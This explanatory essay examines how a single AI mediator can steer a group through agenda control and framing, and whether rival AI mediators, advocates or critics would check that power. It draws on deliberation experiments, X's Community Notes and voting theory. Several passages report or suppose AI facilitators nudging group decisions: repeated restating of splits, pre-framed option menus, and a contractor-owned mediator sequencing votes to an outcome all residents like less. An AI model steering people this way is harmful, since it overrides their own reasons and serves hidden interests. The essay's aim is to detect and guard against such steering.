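# Competing AI mediators as a check on one mediator's power to frame a group's choices

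## How can a single AI mediator steer the group it serves?

An AI mediator collects a group's views and drafts the options, summaries or joint statements that the group then decides on. Most run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have tried them in citizens' assemblies and shared budgeting, largely because human mediators are slow and cannot take in a thousand written opinions. But whoever drafts the options has some power over the outcome, and when one system does all the drafting, the group never sees what another might have drafted. One proposed remedy is to make AI systems compete, either by giving each faction its own AI advocate or by letting the group choose among drafts from several mediators. Whether competition would help depends on what a single mediator can do.

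Suppose a town asks its residents how to spend a $1 million surplus. An AI mediator reads 300 written comments and puts two options to a vote: repair the roads or extend the library.

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a group considers and in what order. If thirty of the comments asked for a tax rebate and the mediator leaves it out, nobody can vote for it, even if it would have beaten both roads and the library in a straight vote. Order can also matter because, with some patterns of preference, the same voters choose a different winner if the order of votes changes.

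A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The town's mediator can describe road repair as safer walking routes to school or as a quicker drive to work. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they bring different considerations to mind when people vote, which can change their opinions. Framing power, as used here, covers both setting the agenda and choosing the frames. The two should be treated separately because a missing option and a slanted description need different fixes.

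The political scientist William Riker coined the word heresthetics in the 1980s for winning by restructuring the choice, for example by adding a new issue, without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 60 of every 100 residents want the roads and 40 want the library. A library supporter who can't change anyone's mind can still propose splitting the roads option by location. If 32 of the 60 want the north side repaired and 28 want the south side, the library wins a three-way vote in which the option with the most votes gets the money. An AI mediator could produce the same ballot without anyone intending it, by breaking a popular proposal into parts to add detail.

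### The Habermas Machine

The best-documented AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. A team at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant dealt privately with the machine and never spoke to the others, an arrangement that professional mediators call caucus mediation.

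A round begins with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group of about five has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving a position and reasons. The average paragraph was 65 words long.

An LLM then reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate "group statements". A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them. For a given person it assigns every candidate a score, *r*, for how far that person is likely to agree with it. The team trained this model on rankings by earlier participants, using a standard formula (the Bradley-Terry model) in which the probability that someone prefers statement *a* to statement *b* is

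1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88 percent. Sorting the scores gives a predicted ranking for each member of the group.

The machine next simulates an election in which each participant's predicted ranking is a ballot of equal weight. It counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. If the results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the strongest chains of victories to find a winner. Under this method, nearly identical candidates do not split the vote, a property known as independence of clones.

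In the main experiments, the machine repeated this procedure to produce several winning statements, which the real participants ranked. They then wrote critiques of the top-ranked statement, again in private. The machine used the opinions, the critiques and that statement to draft revisions, which the participants also ranked. Each participant then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round took about 15 minutes.

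In a head-to-head test, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, although the human mediators were fellow participants with some instruction and a cash incentive, not professionals. People chose the revised statement in 64 to 68 percent of final choices. Groups also moved closer to agreement, measured as the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other, which grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

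In these experiments, some groups rated each other's raw opinions without seeing a mediated statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that much of the convergence in the mediated groups came from the drafted statement, not from reading what others thought. The effect may not be specific to AI, since Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

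### Where the mediator has discretion

The simulated election is a strong safeguard for the stage it covers, but much of the mediator's discretion comes before and after that stage.

A mediator can steer a group from the start by choosing the question. The DeepMind team had an LLM write 10,000 questions from 175 human-written examples, then vetted them for safety and for their potential to provoke varied discussion, which left about 5,500. Participants answered the questions they were given. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a town that lets its mediator ask whether to spend money on roads or the library has already excluded the option of a rebate.

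The pool of candidate statements matters even more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper on the same system, that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its candidates diverse or representative and only avoided proposing exactly the same statement twice. Even with equal votes and a clone-proof count, participants cannot elect a statement that no model wrote, and they see only the drafts that survive the simulated vote.

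The ballots in that vote are predictions, which can be wrong more often for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that the ranking model may mispredict the preferences of people from under-represented groups, people who write in non-standard English and people who struggle to put their views into words. Even a fair count would then include votes these people would never have cast. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct them, which would partly solve the problem.

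A mediator can also steer a group through its wording and omissions. Leaving out whatever divides the group can help the mediator win endorsement, and Tessler and colleagues expect that in large groups this could produce short, bland statements with little substance. Participants' critiques help check this. By the team's measure, the initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. The mediator therefore did not simply favour the majority. But people critique the text in front of them and can easily overlook a missing option or argument, especially one they never thought of.

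The choice of when to stop also affects the statement a group gets. The designers ended the process after one round of critique. Critiques pulled the text toward the minority, so the same members with the same views would get a different statement if the process stopped before that round.

The DeepMind team looked for political slant in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the team found some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from a 39 percent minority to a 51 percent majority. To see whether the machine had caused the shifts, the team scored each statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" and tested whether groups that saw more agree-leaning statements moved further toward agreement. They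 found no significant relationship.

This is decent evidence against a crude push toward one answer, but much weaker evidence about framing. The test would treat two statements as equivalent if they had the same position on the agree-disagree scale, even if one argued from cost and the other from compassion. Comparing groups also wouldn't reveal a frame that appeared equally in all of them.

### The charity experiments

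Direct evidence of steering requires comparing outcomes with and without a mediator. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, made that comparison with real money in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They recruited 879 people, put them in groups of three and had them help divide $7,200 among nine charities.

Each group completed three rounds, each with three charities. Members first set their own percentage split, then discussed it for five minutes in a text chat, then set a split again. Groups that ended in closer agreement carried more weight in the final payout. The first study, with 204 people, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) using the same short prompt, which asked the AI to help the group toward an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with no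 facilitator. In one, the AI summarised the discussion. In the other, which the team called principles-based, it stepped in at particular failures, such as one person dominating or everybody agreeing before anyone had given a reason.

Facilitation did not significantly raise consensus. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 7.1 points both in unfacilitated discussions and under the principles-based facilitator, and by 8.5 under the summarising one. There was little room for improvement, since the median group without a facilitator finished at 100.

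Groups still divided the money differently when they had a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less under the summarising one. With three charities in a round, the average share is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share. Someone who checked only whether the groups agreed would have concluded that the facilitator made no difference.

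Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI facilitator steered groups by repeatedly restating splits that participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals look like settled positions. In one discussion, a participant first proposed giving 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to an orphans' charity. Another preferred 50, 50 and nothing, but offered to change. The facilitator put 50/50/0 to the group and asked several times whether everyone was comfortable with it, and everyone was. It is hard to know how much the repetition added, because the facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a token share for the orphans, and all three participants had favoured the animal charities from the start.

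A discussion led by GPT-5 mini shows agenda control more plainly. Before any participant had expressed a view, the facilitator offered three ready-made splits to pick from or modify. It labelled one "equal", one "urgent need" and one "prevention & long-term". That is a menu and a set of frames in a single message, and two of the three participants went on to answer with the letter of an option. (The group ran out of time without agreeing.)

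The prompt in that first study did not forbid suggestions, whereas both prompts in the second told the AI that it was neutral and must not introduce ideas. Yet the summarising facilitator's prompt also included, as a model of good practice, a line inviting the group to settle its main priority first, "urgency, fairness, or long-term impact". Proposing criteria is a process step, but it also frames the group's choice. Limiting an AI facilitator to process is a common design choice. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) did so, barring its LLM facilitator from making recommendations so that the group would keep its sense of owning the decision, and warned that more active facilitators would risk bias and over-reliance. The restriction is sensible, but the charity results suggest that it does not remove the facilitator's influence over the outcome.

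These results need some caution because Parisi and colleagues designed and sized their experiments to detect changes in consensus, and they describe their analysis of steering as exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, they had eighteen chances to find a shift. The reported significance level for the Global Fund for Women, below 0.001, makes a fluke unlikely, but researchers still need to replicate the finding after predicting the shift in advance. The team also reports that Gemini raised donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study, but that claim is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated rounds of its own.

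The claim about trust is even weaker. The paper states that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome, but its questionnaires contain no question about trust. Average agreement with "I felt heard and understood" was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator, and satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 throughout. When participants chose among the three conditions, they did pick AI facilitation disproportionately often, and many explained that it had included everyone. In the transcripts, however, speaking turns were about as unequal as without a facilitator, and the humans took slightly fewer of them. The safer reading is that people preferred a process that shifted their decisions without making participation more equal. This is still troubling, because a group may prefer a mediator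 that steers it.

### Telling influence from capture

None of this shows that the mediator had captured the group, if capture means that its influence reflects the system's leanings or its owner's interests rather than the members' own reasons. People are supposed to change their minds in a good discussion. It is hard to find a standard for good change that does not assume the right answer beforehand.

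Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use Deliberative Polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, as their standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a set of policy questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. The average change in their answers is an estimate of where informed discussion leads. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States and had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six LLMs. Three quarters discussed policy, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel.

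The influence was substantial. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the average person's answers moved by roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 10. But across the proposals, opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the human polls. This association was statistically significant for the questions on both US politics and AI policy, and it was absent in the control group. If the models' own biases had driven the shifts, their effects probably would not have matched those of balanced briefings and arguments among citizens.

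The AI conversations did not reproduce every effect of the Deliberative Polls, which drew people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After the AI conversations, views were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more so than in the control group, and the partisan gap did not change. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. All six models date from 2025, and the team calls its results a snapshot.

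I think this result is only partly reassuring about a mediator for a town's ballot, because the participants talked to a chatbot one at a time about proposals that someone else had written. No model drafted a joint statement or chose which options went forward, so the experiment tests persuasion but not agenda control. A correlation across 65 proposals could also hold even if there were a strong push the wrong way on one or two of them, which may be all that an interested party needs.

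Agreement within the group doesn't settle whether it was steered, either. In the experiment in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents with no mediating role joined a game in which players had to agree on descriptions of abstract images. Under some conditions the groups converged strongly, but on vaguer descriptions that drew less on human experience. An outsider could easily have mistaken the result for unaided consensus.

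Better evidence would come from changing only the mediator. A test could run the same 300 comments through the town's mediator and a different mediator, many times each. If the outcomes differed between mediators by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the residents' views could not explain the difference, and that would establish steering. To establish capture, the steering would also have to consistently favor one direction across many decisions. Hewitt and colleagues say that shifts that materially benefit the company that made the model deserve the most suspicion.

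Agenda control can be tested more directly, by finding options in the raw comments that the mediator dropped and putting them to a vote against the winner. If the rebate beats the roads, the mediator's selection decided the outcome, even if everyone was content with the process. If dropped options keep winning, and dropping them keeps favouring the same party, the case for capture is strong. Framing can be tested by describing the same options in different, equally accurate words and seeing whether the choice changes. Both tests require someone to keep the original comments and the rejected drafts, which group members do not normally see.

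## What forms can competition between AI mediators take?

Proposals for competition differ mainly in whom each AI serves. An AI advocate argues for one faction. Rival mediators each draft a text for the whole group and compete for the group's approval. A critic looks for faults in a single mediator's work and drafts nothing itself.

In the town with the $1 million surplus, the advocate design would give one AI to the residents who want the roads repaired, another to the library's supporters and a third to the thirty people who asked for a tax rebate. Each AI would write its faction's proposal and argue against the others. Under rival mediation, two or three systems would each read all 300 comments and draft a complete ballot, and the residents would choose which ballot to vote on. With a critic, the town would keep its one mediator, and a second AI would compare the draft ballot with the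 comments and object that the rebate was missing.

These designs differ in who writes the options, who chooses among them, who sets the question, and who picks the contestants (which AIs take part and for whom). The table shows the usual arrangement. The organiser is whoever runs the process, such as a town council or a company it hires.

| Design | Who writes the options? | Who chooses among them? | Who sets the question? | Who picks the contestants? |
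|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate for each faction | Each advocate, for its own faction | The group | The organiser | The organiser decides what counts as a faction; factions may then choose their own AIs |
| Rival mediators | Every mediator, for the whole group | The group, under the organiser's selection rule | The organiser | The organiser |
| One mediator with a critic | The mediator | The group, from the mediator's list | The organiser or the mediator | The organiser, or the company that runs the mediator |

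Whatever the design, the organiser normally still sets the question, so adding advocates would not bring back an option, such as a rebate, that the question had already ruled out.

The power to decide which groups get an advocate is easier to overlook. The rebate's supporters get one only if someone recognises them as a faction, and with 300 comments, an AI may well be sorting people into factions. That AI would then control the agenda through its sorting. Habermolt, a platform on which every participant has an AI agent, avoids the problem by not sorting people at all. Courts limit it by letting each side hire its own lawyer.

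Adding a critic changes the least, because the mediator still writes every option and can ignore the critic's objection unless the rules require a response. If the town let the critic add the rebate to the ballot, the critic would have real power over the agenda, but it would then be a rival mediator.

### The case for organised opposition

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people don't properly understand opposing arguments if they have heard them only from their own teachers, along with refutations. They need to hear them from people who believe them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". A single mediator that summarises both sides is in much the same position as Mill's teachers. Its summary may be fair, but each side's supporters would probably have made their case differently.

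Mill preferred real opponents but thought imitations far better than none. If an important truth has no opponents, he argued, people should invent some and give them the best arguments that could be devised by a skilful devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe what they are saying.

Mill's argument concerns who should speak for the other side, while the political theorist Bernard Manin asks whether that side gets a hearing at all. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), he argues that free speech and a diverse group are not enough to make opposing views confront each other, so organisers should actively arrange for it. The town's comments show how opposing views can fail to meet. One resident praises the library's reading programme and another describes a pothole. They disagree about the budget, but neither has given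 a reason against the other's plan, and 298 more comments like theirs wouldn't provide one. Manin expects that arranging this confrontation would improve decisions, make the choices easier to understand, counteract the fragmentation of public debate and show respect for the minority.

In a review of Manin's book on political deliberation, Niesen (2025) explains that Manin distinguishes deliberation from discussion and conversation, neither of which has to involve contradiction or aim at a decision. People could, in principle, politely list the advantages of rival proposals and stop there. Niesen accepts the point but finds it a bit far-fetched. It is less so for an AI mediator, which can easily produce a courteous list of benefits for every option.

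Niesen also notes that Manin's view conflicts with theories on which everyone will recognise the best solution once somebody proposes it. If people reliably do so, rival mediators may be enough, since more drafts make the best option more likely to appear. If they don't, they also need advocates or a critic to explain what is wrong with each draft.

### Does it matter that an AI may not believe its argument?

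An AI advocate argues for whatever position someone assigns to it, so it is more like a devil's advocate than like Mill's earnest opponent, who believes the position he defends. This is true even if current AI systems have beliefs, which is disputed.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared human groups facing a person who really disagreed with groups facing a person assigned to disagree. Authentic dissent led groups to produce more and better solutions. Assigned dissent was less effective even when the group knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned view, which suggests that something other than the speaker's private belief matters most. A likely explanation is that people treat an assigned objection as part of an exercise, but take an objection seriously when someone raises it unprompted and risks being disliked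 for it.

An AI can argue against a group's majority view so that no member has to do this unpopular job. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". The seniors expected a larger payment and could decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone got the same amount in the end. The researchers also instructed the seniors to prioritize stability and the junior to prioritize ambition. Each group discussed two business decisions, such as whom to promote, for 20 minutes each, one without AI and one with it. In the discussion with AI, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging majority view after about every eight messages.

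People were more satisfied with the AI present. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose the most, from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt to speak up, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, and mental workload also rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. One junior said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but tended to ignore it more over time.

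This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment included only twelve juniors, and the team measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were better. As the charity experiments showed, people can be just as satisfied with a process that has shifted their choices. This experiment also had no human dissenter, so it cannot show whether an AI devil's advocate does better or worse than the assigned humans in Nemeth's study.

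A companion design tries to have the AI voice objections that a group member really holds. In the system that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, a member who is afraid to disagree can send a private message to the AI, which rephrases the objection and presents it to the group as its own. If nobody sends one, the AI makes up a counterargument. This protects the dissenter, but the group can't tell whether an objection is a colleague's real view or one the AI made up. The team has published the design without an experiment, and warns that amplifying minority opinions without validating them could introduce new biases.

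Mill's objection applies less strongly to an actual faction's advocate than to a critic with no constituency, provided that the faction controls its advocate and the group knows it. The thirty residents who want a rebate can instruct their AI, correct it, and disown it if it misrepresents them. Other residents can also check that thirty people support the argument.

### Rival drafts on X's Community Notes

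The largest working example of rival AI drafting is Community Notes, the social network X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, which started in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes to show everyone. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, but having only humans rate them. X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025.

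If a simple majority chose the notes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. The rule that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out in *Birdwatch* looks instead for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, and i_n is the note's score. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. In practice, the scale runs roughly from left to right. The product of the *f* terms is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't. When fitting the model, the algorithm penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large values of the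 *f* terms. It therefore attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoint before raising the note's score.

Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.5. Everyone on the left calls note A helpful and nobody on the right does. Viewpoint fully explains this pattern, adding 0.5 on the left and subtracting 0.5 on the right, so the note's own score is 0. Note B is called helpful by 56 people on the left and 14 on the right, which is 70 percent of each side. Viewpoint explains none of that, so note B scores 0.2, ignoring the penalties. Note B therefore ranks above note A, even though 70 raters called it helpful and 80 called note A helpful. Neither note would have appeared under the 2022 rule, which required a score of at least 0.40.

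In surveys of Twitter users, this rule did better than a supermajority vote. Wojcik and colleagues found that Democrats rated the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

AI writers can compete well with human writers on X's Community Notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum found the AI's notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Yet X displayed only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, about two thirds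 of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher. A platform can therefore affect whose notes are displayed by controlling when each writer may enter, even if it doesn't interfere with the voting.

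X also decides which AI writers may enter. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), from X's own team, describes the terms. A new AI writer has to pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes, covering working links, abuse, and whether the notes address a post's claims without adding opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, as a share of the total. A writer at 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20 percent may submit 500. Requests and other signals from users determine which posts go to the AI writers, but X designed the system that sorts them. Of the 65 accounts that began the admission process, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active when the team wrote.

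X runs some of the AI bots that compete to write its Community Notes. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors, which it described as anonymous, had written half of all visible notes, so the field appeared small but competitive. In October, DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that X ran the bots behind most of the published notes. In September, X's six accounts had written more than 90 percent of all AI notes and 55 percent of all notes shown to users.

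Miller and colleagues emphasise that X's system, the Community Writer, faces the same admission tests, quotas and human raters as everyone else's and uses only the public interface. By their count, it has a somewhat higher success rate than other AI writers combined. DiResta puts its success rate at about 9 percent, in line with the other top AI writers, and attributes its dominance partly to cost, since X can use its own models and search its own posts for free while outsiders must pay. The Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June, of which about 3,600 became visible notes. Most of the drafts never reached a rater, because other models filtered out those they predicted would fail, much as the Habermas Machine uses predictions of approval to select which drafts people judge.

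Humans and AI also compete directly less often than the shared pool suggests. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42 percent had only AI notes, 30 percent had only human notes, and 28 percent had notes proposed by both. Miller and colleagues think the AI-only posts show that human contributors saw no need for an alternative. That may be right, but people may also have given up competing with a system that usually submits first. The Community Writer submitted the earliest surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where it had any competitor.

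AI writers have increased the number of visible notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily total, including both human and AI notes, rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. But most proposed notes are still not shown. DiResta reports that 88 percent remain in the category "needs more ratings", and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never display one.

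More ratings won't always help, because the rule can also block accurate notes when the two sides refuse to agree. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both humans and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed. When no note passes on X, the post has no correction. A town that used the same rule to choose between rival budgets would need to decide in advance what happens if none passes, and whoever benefits from that default would have a reason to prevent agreement.

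### ArgsBase and its moderator

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a system in which a single user proposes a topic and discusses it with two LLM "deliberators" made by different companies. A third LLM moderates. A fourth stays out of the conversation and maintains a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments.

Turkstra and colleagues describe a moderator that sets the agenda, assigns roles and manages turns, but its published instructions give it a smaller role. Fixed rules in the software prevent anyone from speaking twice in a row and bring the user in at least once every three turns. The moderator picks the next speaker only when those rules leave the choice open. It also summarises and asks clarifying questions, and is told not to push the conversation too far in one direction. The user sets the question, but the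 designers pick all the competitors. The fourth model also has considerable framing power, because it alone decides what the side panel lists as agreed or unresolved.

All 12 participants in a trial said the tool had helped them consider multiple perspectives, but one thought the AIs' answers sometimes fitted the user's own views too closely. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may try to please the user or disagree only superficially to look opposed. The instructions may contribute to this. Under them, both deliberators should be polite and constructive, and one should work towards "aligning priorities", but neither has a side to defend. In Manin's terms, that is closer to discussion than to debate. In experiments on AI debate, by contrast, two AIs are assigned opposite answers and a judge picks one.

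## Can a rival stop a mediator from controlling the agenda?

A rival mediator can defeat the crudest form of agenda control by proposing an option that the first mediator left out. It can also reduce the power that comes from choosing the order of votes. Voting theorists have worked out by how much, mostly by studying legislatures and elections, where a committee chair or a political party acts as the mediator. They assume that people's preferences are fixed, so their results don't cover persuasion that changes what people believe.

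### How a lone mediator can get its way

Suppose the town has four ways to use its $1 million surplus. Option a repairs the roads, b extends the library and c pays a tax rebate. Option d pays the rebate through a contractor that keeps a tenth of the money. Three residents, who could stand for three equally large blocs, rank the options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
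| Resident 1 | c | d | a | b |
| Resident 2 | b | c | d | a |
| Resident 3 | a | b | c | d |

Everyone prefers c to d, so d would lose a direct vote against c by three to nothing. But suppose the mediator's owner also owns the contractor. The mediator can schedule three votes in which each winner faces the next option. The first is c against b, and the library (b) wins with the votes of Residents 2 and 3. The second is b against a, and the roads (a) win with the votes of Residents 1 and 3. The third is a against d, and d wins because Residents 1 and 2 prefer a reduced rebate to repaired roads. A majority approved every step, but the town ends up with d, which every resident likes less than c.

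The trick depends on a majority cycle, where majority preferences run in a circle even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Here b beats c, a beats b, d beats a, and c beats d, so no option beats all the others in head-to-head votes (there is no Condorcet winner). Another vote can therefore always replace the current leader, and whoever schedules the votes decides when to stop.

Residents who anticipate later votes can protect themselves, but only under some rules. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses this same pattern of preferences with different letters. If the mediator has to announce its whole agenda in advance and the residents look ahead, it cannot move them from the plain rebate (c) to d. If the contractor's owner prefers the roads (a) to the library (b) and likes the rebate least, the best the mediator can get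 him is the roads. It does this by putting the roads to the vote first and the library second. Residents know that if they reject the roads, the library will then beat the rebate, so the two who prefer the roads to the library vote for the roads.

The protection disappears if the mediator can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. With three rounds, it proposes b, then a, then d, just as before. In the first vote, residents can foresee that accepting b will eventually lead to d. If they reject b, the mediator will use its two remaining rounds to propose b again and then a, and the town will end up with a, the roads. Residents 1 and 2 prefer d to a, so they vote for b. Looking ahead doesn't help them because they have no way to make the mediator stop at c.

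Ali and colleagues prove that a lone agenda setter with enough rounds always gets its favourite outcome if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Adding side payments to any decision creates this condition, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. The result also depends on a deadline, and the setter is much weaker in models where the group can reopen the decision forever. An AI mediator that drafts new proposals during a meeting with a fixed finishing time is close to the case in which the setter is strongest.

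The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of options at once, so a mediator can't steer the result by choosing the order of votes. Given the three ballots above, it would rule out d and leave a, b and c tied. But if the mediator drafted only a and d, d would still win by two votes to one.

### What changes when two mediators compete

Now suppose two mediators each propose one option without knowing what the other will propose. The residents choose between the two options by majority vote, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows what happens to a mediator that proposes c or d.

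| If the rival proposes | Proposing c | Proposing d |
|---|---|---|
| a | Wins, and the town gets c | Wins, and the town gets d |
| b | Loses, and the town gets b | Loses, and the town gets b |
| c | Ties, and the town gets c | Loses, and the town gets c |
| d | Wins, and the town gets c | Ties, and the town gets d |

A mediator designed only to win never does worse by proposing c than by proposing d, and it does better if the rival proposes c or d, so it has no reason to propose d. This holds even if nobody detects the contractor's involvement or judges d unfair.

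An option x covers an option y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Option d beats only a, and c beats both d and a, so c covers d. No option covers any of the other three. For example, the library beats the rebate but doesn't cover it, because the rebate beats the roads and the library doesn't.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980. It consists of all the options that no other option covers. One of his early observations, which he recalls in *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller, 2006), was that if everyone prefers one option to another, the first always covers the second. Everyone prefers c to d, so anyone who prefers d to the roads must also prefer c to the roads, and c wins every vote that d would win. Competition for votes therefore protects a group from any proposal that is worse for everybody than some other available proposal, as long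 as a rival is free to make the better one.

Covering also explains why the lone mediator could not reach d with an agenda announced in advance. According to Ali and colleagues, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that voters who look ahead at a fixed agenda never end up with an option that the starting point covers. Richard McKelvey showed in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties* (1986) that one set of options, those that no other option covers, contains the outcomes of elections between two candidates, bargaining in small committees, and votes by far-sighted legislators who set their own agenda.

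The options in the uncovered set still form a cycle, in which the rebate beats the roads, the roads beat the library, and the library beats the rebate. Two mediators choosing among them are in effect playing rock, paper, scissors, so a rival who can predict a mediator's proposal can beat it. Each mediator's best plan is to pick a, b or c at random with equal probability. Against a rival doing this, d would win a third of the time and lose two thirds, while c would win, lose and tie equally often. Duggan and Jackson prove more generally that in elections between two candidates, even candidates who randomise choose only from a version of the uncovered set.

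So competition keeps out d but does not settle which of the other three the town gets. That depends partly on luck, which no single mediator controls. This may not be a bad result. *Pluralism and Social Choice* (Miller, 1983) points out that the preference patterns that produce cycles are largely the ones that pluralists, who value a politics of many shifting groups, regard as good for a democracy's stability. A resident who loses in a cycle this year can find a majority against the winner next year, and so has a reason to keep taking part.

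### One issue or many

Competition works best when the options differ in only one respect. Suppose the town has already chosen the roads and only has to decide how much to spend. Each resident has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal beats every other proposal and majority preferences don't cycle. Half the remaining voters want at least as much as the median voter and half want no more, so the median voter and one of these halves form a majority against any change.

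Two mediators competing for votes should converge on what the median resident wants. If the median resident wants $400,000 and one mediator proposes $600,000, the other can win with $500,000, and the first can then win with $450,000. Anthony Downs made this argument about political parties in 1957.

A lone mediator can exploit the group even here. Suppose the town spends nothing on roads if it rejects the mediator's only proposal. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that when voters care only about distance from their ideal, a proposal beats another exactly when the median voter prefers it. The median resident's ideal is $400,000, so they would rather spend $790,000, which is $390,000 too much, than nothing, which is $400,000 too little. A mediator that favours a paving company could therefore get $790,000 approved. A rival that proposed $400,000 would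 beat it and nearly halve the bill.

Real competitors don't always converge like this. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*, notes that the prediction fails even for the United States, whose elections inspired Downs's theory. Parties have members, donors and convictions, which AI mediators built only to win approval might lack. Rival AIs may also converge, whatever voters want, because they learned from similar training data.

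With two or more issues, a Condorcet winner almost never exists. Suppose the town has to decide how much to spend on roads and how much on the library. Each resident's ideal budget is a point on a graph, with road spending on one axis and library spending on the other. A budget is generally unbeatable only if it is one resident's ideal and everyone else's ideals pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. This arrangement is rare because a slight change in one resident's views breaks the symmetry.

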